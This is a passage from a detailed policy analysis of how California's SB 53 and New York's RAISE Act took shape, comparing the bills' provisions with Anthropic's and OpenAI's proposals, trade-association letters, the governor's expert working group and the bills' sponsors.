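| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summary for the state |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

### The revenue threshold

The clearest official link between SB 53 and a company's proposal is a footnote about the revenue threshold in a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee noted that the expert working group convened by Newsom considered computing power an imperfect way to decide which developers to regulate and suggested using it, if at all, as a first filter. In response, Wiener agreed to a second test, under which a large developer would also need annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee said the aim was to avoid burdening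 smaller start-ups. It described the threshold as "recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited the company's post of 7 July.

The working group's report is an unlikely source for this test, because the report advised against it. The group wrote that small companies can build influential and potentially dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A size test could also catch big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The group therefore cautioned against "customary developer-level metrics" that take no account of how the AI industry works, and annual revenue is such a metric. The committee's July analysis does not mention this warning, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis includes it only in a letter from the bill's opponents.

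On this point, legislators chose an approach that Anthropic had just published and that the state's expert working group had advised against. Anthropic's post is therefore a more plausible source for this provision than it would be for one the working group had also recommended.

The documented attribution is still weak. "Referenced" shows where the figure had appeared, but not whether Wiener took it from there. His staff could have settled on a round number and cited Anthropic to show that a leading developer could accept it. The 8 July text already stated an intention to spare smaller companies, and the vetoed SB 1047 had also used $100 million, though as a training cost. Wiener also left out Anthropic's alternative spending test and combined the revenue test with the computing threshold.

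The $100 million threshold lasted less than seven weeks. The Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text puts it at $500 million. The analysis repeats the July explanation about smaller start-ups almost word for word, with the new number, and does not name anyone who asked for the increase.

Legislators probably made the change at the Appropriations Committee's hearing on 29 August, the only recorded step between the July text and the September one at which they could have amended the bill. The committee holds bills that would cost the state money in its suspense file, then decides on them in bulk. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), shows that 261 Senate bills were on the file when the chair, Buffy Wicks, opened the hearing. Such hearings seldom include a public explanation of individual amendments.

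In September the privacy committee listed the increase in the revenue threshold among changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". No opponent asked for a higher threshold in the letters that the analyses print. Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to any test based on a developer's size. After the increase they complained that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in SB 1047 and not in SB 53. It argued that cost is a poor measure of danger, and did not say that the figure was too low.

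No official paper identifies who wanted the revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million. The change helped frontier developers with revenues between those two figures, which no longer had to publish a safety framework. It did not help OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose revenues were already well above $500 million. The law still has a revenue test, but it no longer contains the $100 million threshold, the only figure in SB 53 that an official paper connects to a company's proposal.

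### Two other matches with Anthropic's proposal

The July amendments match Anthropic's proposal in two further places, and the committee did not comment on either. The 8 July text banned false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer managed it. The amendments extended the ban to statements about whether a developer had followed its own protocol, which was the main rule in Anthropic's proposal.

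They also gave developers 30 days to correct a breach, the same period as in Anthropic's outline. California's version was narrower because it applied only to a first violation that the developer committed unknowingly and that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that forgot to publish a report, for example, could publish it within 30 days of the Attorney General's notice and pay no penalty.

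Both provisions were missing from the bill on 8 July and appeared in the committee's amendments nine days after Anthropic published its proposal. The committee cited Anthropic's post, so its staff had read it by then. But there are other possible explanations. Legislators who had banned lies about risk might naturally have banned lies about compliance too. Thirty days is a common period for correcting breaches, and Anthropic proposed it only in its outline, which the committee did not cite. The trade associations had asked for 60 days, so the committee may have offered them half.

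These are still parallels, not documented attributions. The finished act has no 30-day clause, but this is weak evidence that the drafters ignored Anthropic's proposal, because the bill contained such a clause for several weeks before legislators removed it.

### What legislators removed before the final vote

The September list of concessions to opponents includes removing independent audits. The July amendments would have required each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and where the protocol was too vague to judge compliance. The Attorney General would have received a summary within 30 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had argued for audits at length, comparing developers that assess themselves to students who grade their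 own exams. The committee chose 2030 because the working group had received comments that there were too few qualified auditors.

The audits were still in the bill on 20 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee analysed it. The Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text repeats the July summary of the bill's main additions but omits the audits, so legislators had probably removed them by then. However, the floor analysis is an unreliable guide to dates because staff copied parts of it from older papers. One sentence describes a duty on operators of computing clusters that was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

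The letters, as printed in the analyses, do not explain why the audits were removed. CalChamber and its allies wrote their July letter about a version of the bill that did not yet include audits, and by September the audits were gone. Neither the July letter, the September letter, nor the one from Chamber of Progress mentions audits. Someone must have objected in the six weeks between the July and September letters, but the official papers do not show who.

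The list also includes a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. This sounds like a tenfold reduction, but the July scheme had several tiers:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing breach that created no serious danger;
- up to $100,000 for a breach that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
- up to $1 million for a first breach that was both, and up to $10 million for each later one.

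The enacted law replaces the tiers with a single maximum penalty of $1 million, which was a concession to some developers but not to all. Companies that knowingly and repeatedly create serious danger benefited. But a company that publishes a report late by mistake saw its maximum rise from $10,000 to $1 million and lost the 30 days it had to correct a first mistake, though a court is unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a late report.

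Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The July version of the bill counted freelancers, unpaid advisers and other outsiders who worked on catastrophic risk as employees. The enacted version leaves out auditors and red-teamers, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. Companies often hire outsiders for this work, and those outsiders may be the first to see that a published safety claim is wrong.

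Legislators also removed the July text's requirement that developers publish on their websites any assessment of risk from internal use. The enacted law requires only the confidential summaries.

Some July provisions were dropped without a specific entry on the September list. Wiener had agreed that developers would disclose whether they could shut a model down and report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Developers would also have had to publish their reasons for releasing each model. None of these duties is in the enacted law. The committee introduced its list with "including", so it did not claim that the list was complete.

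At least one late change broadened the bill. The 17 July text imposed no transparency duties on developers with revenue below $100 million, however powerful their models. The final version places its basic duties on every frontier developer, so a company with $50 million in revenue and a very large model has more duties under the enacted law than it would have had under the July text.

Pressure on the state budget may explain some changes that look like concessions to industry. The Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need eight new staff and about $2 million a year to carry out the July version, a cost the department said it could not absorb. The final bill moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. It also dropped the audits, so the Attorney General would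 not have to review auditors' summaries.

### What the trade associations asked for

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took the position "oppose unless amended", so their letters list demands that a reader can compare with the final text. The privacy committee printed long extracts from two of the letters, one in July about the 8 July version and one in September about the final version.

| Request | Letter | SB 53 as enacted | Result |
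|---|---|---|---|
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not on the developer's size | July, September | Uses computing power and revenue | Refused |
| Free the original developer from duties for models that unaffiliated companies modify | July, September | No such limit | Refused |
| Exclude risks from public information, federal operations and immaterial contributions | July | Excludes all three | Granted |
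| Exclude cyberattacks, blackmail and theft by deception | July | Counts them only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Partly granted |
| Reduce overlapping definitions | July | Folds "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" | Granted |
| Drop the duty to describe safety measures "in specific detail" | July | Asks how the developer approaches each topic | Granted |
| Accept existing model cards and high-level summaries | July | Accepts both | Granted |
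| Ban only intentional or reckless false statements | July | Exempts honest and reasonable statements | Partly granted |
| Allow redaction of other confidential or proprietary information | July | Does not add this ground | Refused |
| Do not define contractors as employees | July | Protects employees only | Granted |
| Do not give the Attorney General unchecked power over coverage | July | Leaves changes to the legislature | Granted |
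| Leave whistleblowers to existing law | September | Adds a new chapter for AI | Refused |
| Make the 15-day deadline for incident reports flexible | July, September | Keeps 15 days but allows amended reports | Partly granted |
| Allow 60 days to correct a breach | July, September | No such period | Refused |
| Penalise only material failures | July, September | Covers lesser failures, with fines that depend on severity | Refused |

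The associations won six of their fifteen requests in full and three in part. All nine were in the July letter, because legislators made no changes to the bill after the September letter. Legislators refused the requests that would have changed the bill's basic design, such as those for coverage based on risk and a general limit on responsibility for modified models.

A match in this table does not prove that the associations caused the change, since others may have asked for the same thing. The best evidence that they did concerns the three exclusions from catastrophic risk. In one sentence of their July letter, the associations listed "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and federal operations (written as "federation operation", presumably a slip). Neither the 8 July text nor the committee's amendments contained these exclusions, but the final bill has all three. The California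 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed the new exemptions among its responses to opponents.

The dated request, the matching change and the official explanation come close to documenting that the letter prompted the change, although the committee credited "opposition" in general and not this letter. Wiener could also have brought back two of the three exclusions from his own earlier bill, SB 1047, which had similar ones for public information and for immaterial contributions.

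The Attorney General's power over coverage is another strong case. In July the associations objected to giving that office "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law. They suggested that yearly review by a legislative committee would be better than the bill's plan, but didn't quite endorse such a review. The final law instead has the Department of Technology give yearly advice, and it returns the decision to the legislature, as the associations wanted.

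Legislators went further on contractors than the letter asked. The associations worried that calling contractors "employees" could cause them to be misclassified under other laws, so they proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both groups and achieve the bill's aim. Legislators instead adopted "covered employee" and left contractors out. Another opponent may have wanted that result, or the drafters may have gone further than necessary. A reader who knew only that industry had objected to the contractor clause would probably blame the associations for more than they had requested in writing.

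Despite the concessions, the associations still opposed the bill in September, though they thanked legislators for "meaningful improvements." The Senate floor analysis lists all three as opponents.

### OpenAI's letter to the governor

OpenAI took its request to Newsom instead of the legislature. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor about state AI rules in general, without mentioning SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code of practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He gave the example of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models in cooperation with developers.

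OpenAI was well placed to benefit because it already worked with CAISI and had recently announced that it would sign the EU code. Lehane argued that state rules should not duplicate those of other democratic governments, and that federal agencies, unlike states, could run tests involving sensitive national security information. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and presented the choice as between clear national standards and a patchwork of state laws.

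The final version of SB 53 contains a clause on federal rules that was not in the July texts. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as an alternative way to comply. The clause resembles OpenAI's request, but it differs in four ways:

- It covers only federal rules, so the EU code cannot qualify.
- It covers laws, regulations and guidance, but not an agreement between one company and an agency.
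- The federal rules must be at least about as strict as California's and must aim to deal with catastrophic risk.
- It applies to the reporting of critical safety incidents, not to safety frameworks or transparency reports.

The most important difference is that Lehane's wording would have let a company meet California's requirements "when they sign" a parallel framework, while the act requires a company that uses the federal route to comply with the federal rule's standards. Californians would also have lost much of the public disclosure that SB 53 was meant to provide under Lehane's proposal, because the EU code does not require full publication.

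California therefore dropped OpenAI's request about the EU code and adopted, at most, a much weaker version of its request about federal agreements. The clause entered the bill between 17 July and 5 September, and OpenAI wrote in the middle of that period, so it could have had some influence, but no official paper connects the clause to its request. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left the clause out of its list of concessions and suggested that it might prepare the way for a national standard on incident reporting. Anthropic had also told the committee that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, so the clause suited companies on both sides of the debate about the bill.

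Lehane also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. Within about three weeks, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the change, but Lehane named no figure in it, and many people in California politics wanted to protect start-ups. The committee had already given that reason for the $100 million threshold in July, before OpenAI sent the letter.

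OpenAI later changed its approach to California and by August 2026 wanted the state to regulate more, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Negotiations outside the printed record

The analyses identify who accepted an amendment more often than who proposed it. In July the privacy committee wrote repeatedly that "the author has agreed" to a change. This records Wiener's consent, but the idea could have come from committee staff, a sponsor, a company or the governor's office. The Assembly Appropriations Committee came closest to acknowledging these other participants when it wrote that the bill combined the working group's advice, parts of SB 1047 and "input from other stakeholders", whom it did not name.

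Newsom's influence on SB 53 is especially hard to trace. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and could have vetoed SB 53, so legislators had good reason to learn what he would accept. The analyses quote his veto message at length but report no request from his office about SB 53. Such requests usually reach a bill's author in private, and legislators would have had to satisfy them by 5 September. If a company persuaded the governor's staff to ask for a change, the official papers would show the amendment as Wiener's.

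The printed positions are also out of date. The Senate floor analysis of 12 September includes a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General can adjust the bill's coverage, though legislators had already removed that power. Its list of supporters, which staff verified on 9 September, omits Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill on 8 September. A company's absence from such a list is therefore poor evidence that it stayed out of the talks. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta appear in the lists as neither supporters nor opponents.

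The trade associations' members evidently disagreed about parts of the bill. CalChamber and its allies put several of their July requests under a heading about "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and urged legislators not to give some firms a competitive advantage. They did not name the companies on either side.

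## Earlier sources of the same provisions: expert report, advocates and voluntary commitments

Most of SB 53's main duties predate Anthropic's July 2025 proposal. Several appeared in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and one goes back to company policies from 2023. Two documents help date these duties. One is Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, asking for changes to SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2024). The other is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the final report of Newsom's expert working group.

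| Provision | Earliest version traced | Other versions before July 2025 | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | May 2024: Seoul commitments; by July 2024: SB 1047; June 2025: RAISE Act, working group report | From 8 July 2025 |
| System card or transparency report | 2023: voluntary commitments to the Biden administration and the G7 | June 2025: working group report | From 8 July 2025 |
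| Incident reporting | By July 2024: SB 1047 | June 2025: RAISE Act, working group report | From 8 July 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection specific to AI | 2024: SB 1047; an open letter from AI company staff | June 2025: working group report | From early 2025 |
| Outside assessment | By August 2024: SB 1047's compulsory audits | By June 2025: bills in New York and Illinois; working group report | Audits from 17 July 2025, gone by 2 September |

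The date "by July 2024" comes from Anthropic's letter of that month, which describes the provision as part of SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that bill in February, so the provision may be some months older. The date for system cards is when companies promised governments that they would publish such documents, though some companies already did.

### From company policies to SB 1047

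After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller AI developer Magic adopted similar policies. Under such a policy, a developer tests each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and promises stricter safety and security measures once a model crosses a set threshold. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

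Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that Wiener released an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy. He is therefore unlikely to have based the outline on Anthropic's published text, though people in the field had been discussing such ideas.

SB 1047 required a "safety and security protocol", which Anthropic called "broadly similar in spirit" to the companies' voluntary frameworks. The rest of the bill went well beyond company practice. Developers would have had to write the protocol before they began training a model, be able to shut the model down, and submit their safeguards to outside auditors. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version in which a new Frontier Model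 Division would review developers' annual certifications, so Anthropic's 2025 idea that developers should certify their own compliance had a precedent in a bill that much of the industry fought. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI argued that regulation was a federal matter, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

### Anthropic's 2024 letters and the veto

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a safety protocol but let the company decide the contents. Unless catastrophic danger was imminent, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish its protocol, didn't follow it or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had exercised reasonable care.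 Anthropic argued that safety methods were still being researched, so officials who prescribed them could easily choose the wrong ones. Its own staff had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in August. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes a statement by Wiener that he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". No official paper on SB 53 credits a company so directly with changing the text. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had suggested. Anthropic now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

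The table follows six of Anthropic's requests from July 2024 into the amended SB 1047 and then into SB 53.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Let each company decide what its protocol contains | Partly granted: state guidance not binding, but auditors would check for "reasonable care" | Granted |
| Create no new state body for frontier models | Partly granted: Frontier Model Division removed, some of its powers moved to another agency | Granted |
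| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused | Granted, except for imminent danger |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees, and to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused | Partly granted: employees only, but serious dangers also count |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing services | Refused | Granted |
| Let the quality of the protocol affect liability after a catastrophe | Granted | Dropped |

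SB 53 gave Anthropic more of what it had requested in 2024 than the amended SB 1047 did. The most specific match is the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had argued that a 72-hour limit would distract the people trying to deal with an incident. SB 1047 kept the 72 hours, and New York's legislature chose the same limit in June 2025, so the 15 days in SB 53's text of 8 July 2025 did not come from either. The number cannot have come from Anthropic's 2025 proposal, which did not cover incidents. It could have come from Anthropic's 2024 letter or from the EU's AI Act, which sets 15 days as the normal limit for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems.

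In its letter, Anthropic had also asked that developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, which resembles SB 53's rule on redactions. Wiener knew the letter well because he had amended an earlier bill in response to it. But other companies had also attacked SB 1047's new agency and its power over safety methods, and after the veto Wiener had reason to drop both regardless of Anthropic's view. These similarities don't establish that SB 53 drew on the letter, although the letter is a more likely source than the July 2025 post.

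SB 53 gave Anthropic less on liability than it had wanted. The company had called its rule on responsibility after a catastrophe "the core of the proposal". In August 2024 it warned Newsom that under transparency rules alone, "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Critics later made much the same complaint about SB 53. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (MultiState, 2025) reports that Wiener announced the 2025 text with the words "No liability". Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, and its own 2025 proposal contained no such liability rule.

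The Assembly had passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom agreed in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", but objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then asked three people to lead a group that would produce that analysis.

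### What the working group recommended

The three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. Anthropic later described the group as "academics and industry experts". But the report lists all its contributors under universities or Carnegie, and none of its 24 outside reviewers under an AI company, though such a list can leave out a professor's business interests.

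Bommasani and colleagues neither supported nor opposed any bill. They set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", with these main recommendations:

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, and tests before release. The public should also learn more about how people use the models. Disclosure should usually be public, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm.
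- **Outside assessment.** Independent researchers need legal protection, since many companies' terms of service let them ban or sue people who test their models for dangers.
- **Whistleblowers.** Legislators should consider protecting staff who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's safety policy but no law. Covering contractors would improve accountability at some extra cost.
- **Incidents.** Developers should have to report harmful events, and users should be able to. The definition should start narrow so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones.
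- **Coverage.** Legislators should choose thresholds that fit a law's purpose and make them easy to change.

On incident reporting, the group built on a recommendation from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body. Some of the group's members had helped write that recommendation. The reporting duty therefore has one source among policy experts that is independent of any company blueprint.

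The evidence for transparency came partly from other industries. Tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that cast doubt on them. Oil companies had predicted global warming accurately but told the public that the science was uncertain. The group concluded from these cases that governments need access to what companies know and an independent check on what they say, though it said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It also argued that governments should act early, because the early internet's designers had left security problems that later engineers could not easily remove. It cited seat belt requirements and building codes as examples of rules that had worked without severely harming an industry.

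For AI itself, the group relied on the *2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores major developers on how much they disclose. Developers averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how they reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of their models after release. These figures support the case for a legal duty to publish and are further evidence that voluntary disclosure was patchy.

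Companies' own publications influenced the report and helped make the case for regulation, whether or not the companies intended this. The group argued that the evidence of severe risk had grown since its March draft, and much of the evidence it cited came from developers. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out a similar danger.

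### What industry told the group

Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) said that the final report incorporated public feedback on the draft. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 submissions. Industry, academia and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The group summarised the comments without naming the commenters or saying which sector had made which point.

Some of the comments sound like a developer's, but an academic could have made any of them, so tone is not enough to attribute them to companies. Several respondents objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil, arguing that AI companies already publish safety reports, system cards and scaling policies. Others wanted more redaction, more disclosure to officials instead of the public, or more attention to cost. Several warned that outside evaluation was still immature and lacked agreed standards.

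In its revisions, the group added a discussion of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and more on aligning California's rules with those of other jurisdictions. Companies would probably have welcomed both. But the group also added material on whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, more evidence of severe risk, and a stronger argument for covering models that companies use only internally. Only some respondents published their submissions, so a researcher could match only part of the industry's input with these changes.

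### Traces of the report in SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection viewed SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the working group's advice, and two passages in the bill's 8 July text support that view.

The first concerns outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know the "time and depth of pre-deployment access" that a developer gave outside evaluators, whether those evaluators were independent, and whether the developer restricted what they could disclose. The bill required developers to publish the "time and extent of predeployment access", whether the evaluator was independent, and any limits on what it could disclose. The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

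The second concerns coverage. The group named three practical tests for a threshold: how early a developer can know that it has crossed it, how easily anyone can measure it, and its "external verifiability", or whether outsiders can check the result. The 8 July text required the Attorney General to consider the same three points, in the same order, when revising the bill's coverage, and it also used the phrase "external verifiability". These tests and their wording are more distinctive than a general duty to publish a safety plan, so the match is much stronger evidence of borrowing than any resemblance between SB 53 and Anthropic's 2025 proposal.

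Legislators also adopted the group's mixed system of incident reporting, which is compulsory for developers and voluntary for the public. But SB 53 gives no legal protection to independent researchers who test models, which was the group's most concrete suggestion for outside assessment. The committee presented its plan for annual audits as carrying out the group's advice, although the group had not proposed a fixed yearly audit.

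MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found the draft report surprisingly close to the final version of SB 1047, even though Li had lobbied against that bill. So some of what SB 53 took from the experts may have originally come from Wiener and his allies.

### Cuéllar's appointment at Anthropic

Cuéllar later joined the company whose proposal most resembles the law. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January 2026 that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public-benefit mission. On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. His work includes relations with the US and foreign governments. In announcing the appointment, Anthropic mentioned his role in leading California's working group and said he had left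 the Trust to take the job.

Cuéllar joined the Trust seven months after the working group's final report and Anthropic itself more than thirteen months after it. These dates do not show that Anthropic influenced the report. Cuéllar was one of three leaders, two other people were the lead writers, and many more drafted and reviewed the text. The report's contents also suggest that it was not written to favour Anthropic. It cautioned against thresholds such as annual revenue, but Anthropic proposed a revenue threshold three weeks later. It also recommended incident reporting and legal protection for outside testers, which Anthropic's proposal did not include.

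The appointment shows that a leader of the state's expert group and the company found their views compatible enough to work together. Anthropic may have chosen him partly because of the report, in which case the report influenced the hiring rather than the reverse. But people who advise governments sometimes hope to work for the companies affected by their advice, and that hope can influence the advice without leaving any record. Evidence that he and Anthropic had discussed a post before June 2025 would make the suspicion that this happened here much more serious. Neither Dastin nor Anthropic's August announcement gives the date when the company first approached him.

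### The three sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organisation that promotes it and works with the legislator who introduces it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, an AI advocacy group; Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety policy; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues. At least one of them, Economic Security California Action, had also co-sponsored the earlier bill SB 1047, according to its press release *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024).

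Encode AI (2025) published a joint statement by three groups on 9 July, the day Wiener announced the expanded bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action praised CalCompute as a public alternative to computing power that a few wealthy companies control. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project said the bill would let people see how developers keep their systems secure. Nathan Calvin of Encode credited the working group's insights and the "voluntary commitments made by major tech companies". None of them mentioned Anthropic's proposal of two days earlier or claimed to have written a particular clause.

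Encode had also led opposition to a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, organising five open letters together representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium about a week before Wiener expanded SB 53. If the moratorium had passed, it could have blocked the bill whatever its contents, so the sponsors' influence extended beyond drafting.

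### Three accounts of authorship

Companies may have written the model for the law, but the dates suggest that legislators did not simply copy Anthropic's July 2025 proposal. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, with duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, 25 days before that proposal appeared. SB 53's expanded text is dated one day after the proposal, and by then its drafters had already worked in the details of the June report. The dates do not rule out earlier company influence, however. Almost a year before the proposal, Anthropic had asked for a published protocol with contents of the company's choosing, in a letter to the committee chair who oversaw the amendments to both California bills.

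A second account is that the provisions came from advocates and experts. It explains the incident reports, the whistleblower rights and CalCompute better than the first account, since these came from SB 1047, the working group or the sponsors. It explains the safety framework less well because, although advocates and experts wanted to make frameworks compulsory, companies had produced the first ones, and the experts cited these as a basis for their advice.

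The participants themselves gave the third account, that both sides turned existing company practice into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office, Encode and Anthropic all described SB 53 this way, and all three had a reason to. Politicians and advocates could make a new regulation sound moderate by saying that companies had already agreed to it, and Anthropic could present itself as a leader whose competitors needed to catch up. The account still fits the safety frameworks and system cards well, because companies had already published those documents, but it fits the incident reports poorly.

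Anthropic's influence is most plausible in the limits on what the state can demand. Wiener's 2023–24 bill would have let officials and auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Anthropic objected, Wiener made some concessions, and Newsom vetoed the amended bill. SB 53 instead lets developers decide their own precautions. Anthropic argued for this approach earlier and in more detail than the working group did, but the veto gave Wiener a strong reason to adopt it even without the company's advice.

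## New York's RAISE Act: a passed bill rewritten on California's model

Most of the text of New York's RAISE Act comes from California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she said that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to *TechCrunch*'s report *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The borrowing is documented, but the source is another state rather than a company. It is less clear why Hochul wanted California's text when New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill six months earlier.

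### How a governor can rewrite a passed bill

New York's governor can wait months before acting on a bill that both houses have passed. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that Governor Hochul could put off requesting the RAISE Act until the end of the year. Once a bill reaches her, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. She can also offer to sign the bill if its sponsors and legislative leaders agree to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, with the changes she wants. MultiState reports that Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors.

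The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025, but the bill did not reach Hochul until 9 December, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The legislature was not due back until January, and the sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had a few days to agree terms or risk a veto.

They also had some leverage, because once Hochul signed the original act, it would take effect after 90 days unless the legislature changed it. San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local news outlet, gave the deadline as 19 March. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. Read literally, those dates mean the original act was in force for about a week.

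The talks produced few public documents. In California, committee staff analysed successive versions of SB 53 and printed opponents' letters. Hochul, however, negotiated after New York's committees had finished with the bill, and she did not publish her draft. The public saw a short approval memo in December and the finished amendment in January. Everything known about the draft comes from journalists whose sources had seen it or knew of the talks.

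### What legislators removed before the bill passed

The bill had already lost two of its main parts by June. Bores's memo introducing it said that AI laboratories should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares that memo with the later texts.

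The March 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It would also have protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks. The version that passed, dated 9 June, contains neither provision. Bores's office said that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

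Several accounts wrongly say the passed bill required audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists them among the bill's requirements, and so does a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 53 links to an earlier print of the New York bill, which could lead readers to the same mistake. Legislators had dropped the audits before the final vote, so neither Hochul nor the lobbyists who pressed her in the autumn removed them.

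Companies could comment on the bill before it was public. Bores told Transformer in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (2025) that he had given the leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and a second in December 2024. He said some responded with "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California declined to suggest edits. He did not say which changes came from which company.

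Those early drafts complicate any claim that Anthropic's July 2025 proposal was the model for state laws. Three provisions of Anthropic's outline had close counterparts in the March print of New York's bill. The print required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and to keep their safety protocols while a model was in use and for five years afterward. It also forbade them to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements" in or about the documents it required. Because the print came first, the July proposal cannot have been its source, but Anthropic may have taken these ideas from the bill, or both may have used an older text.

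### The three texts

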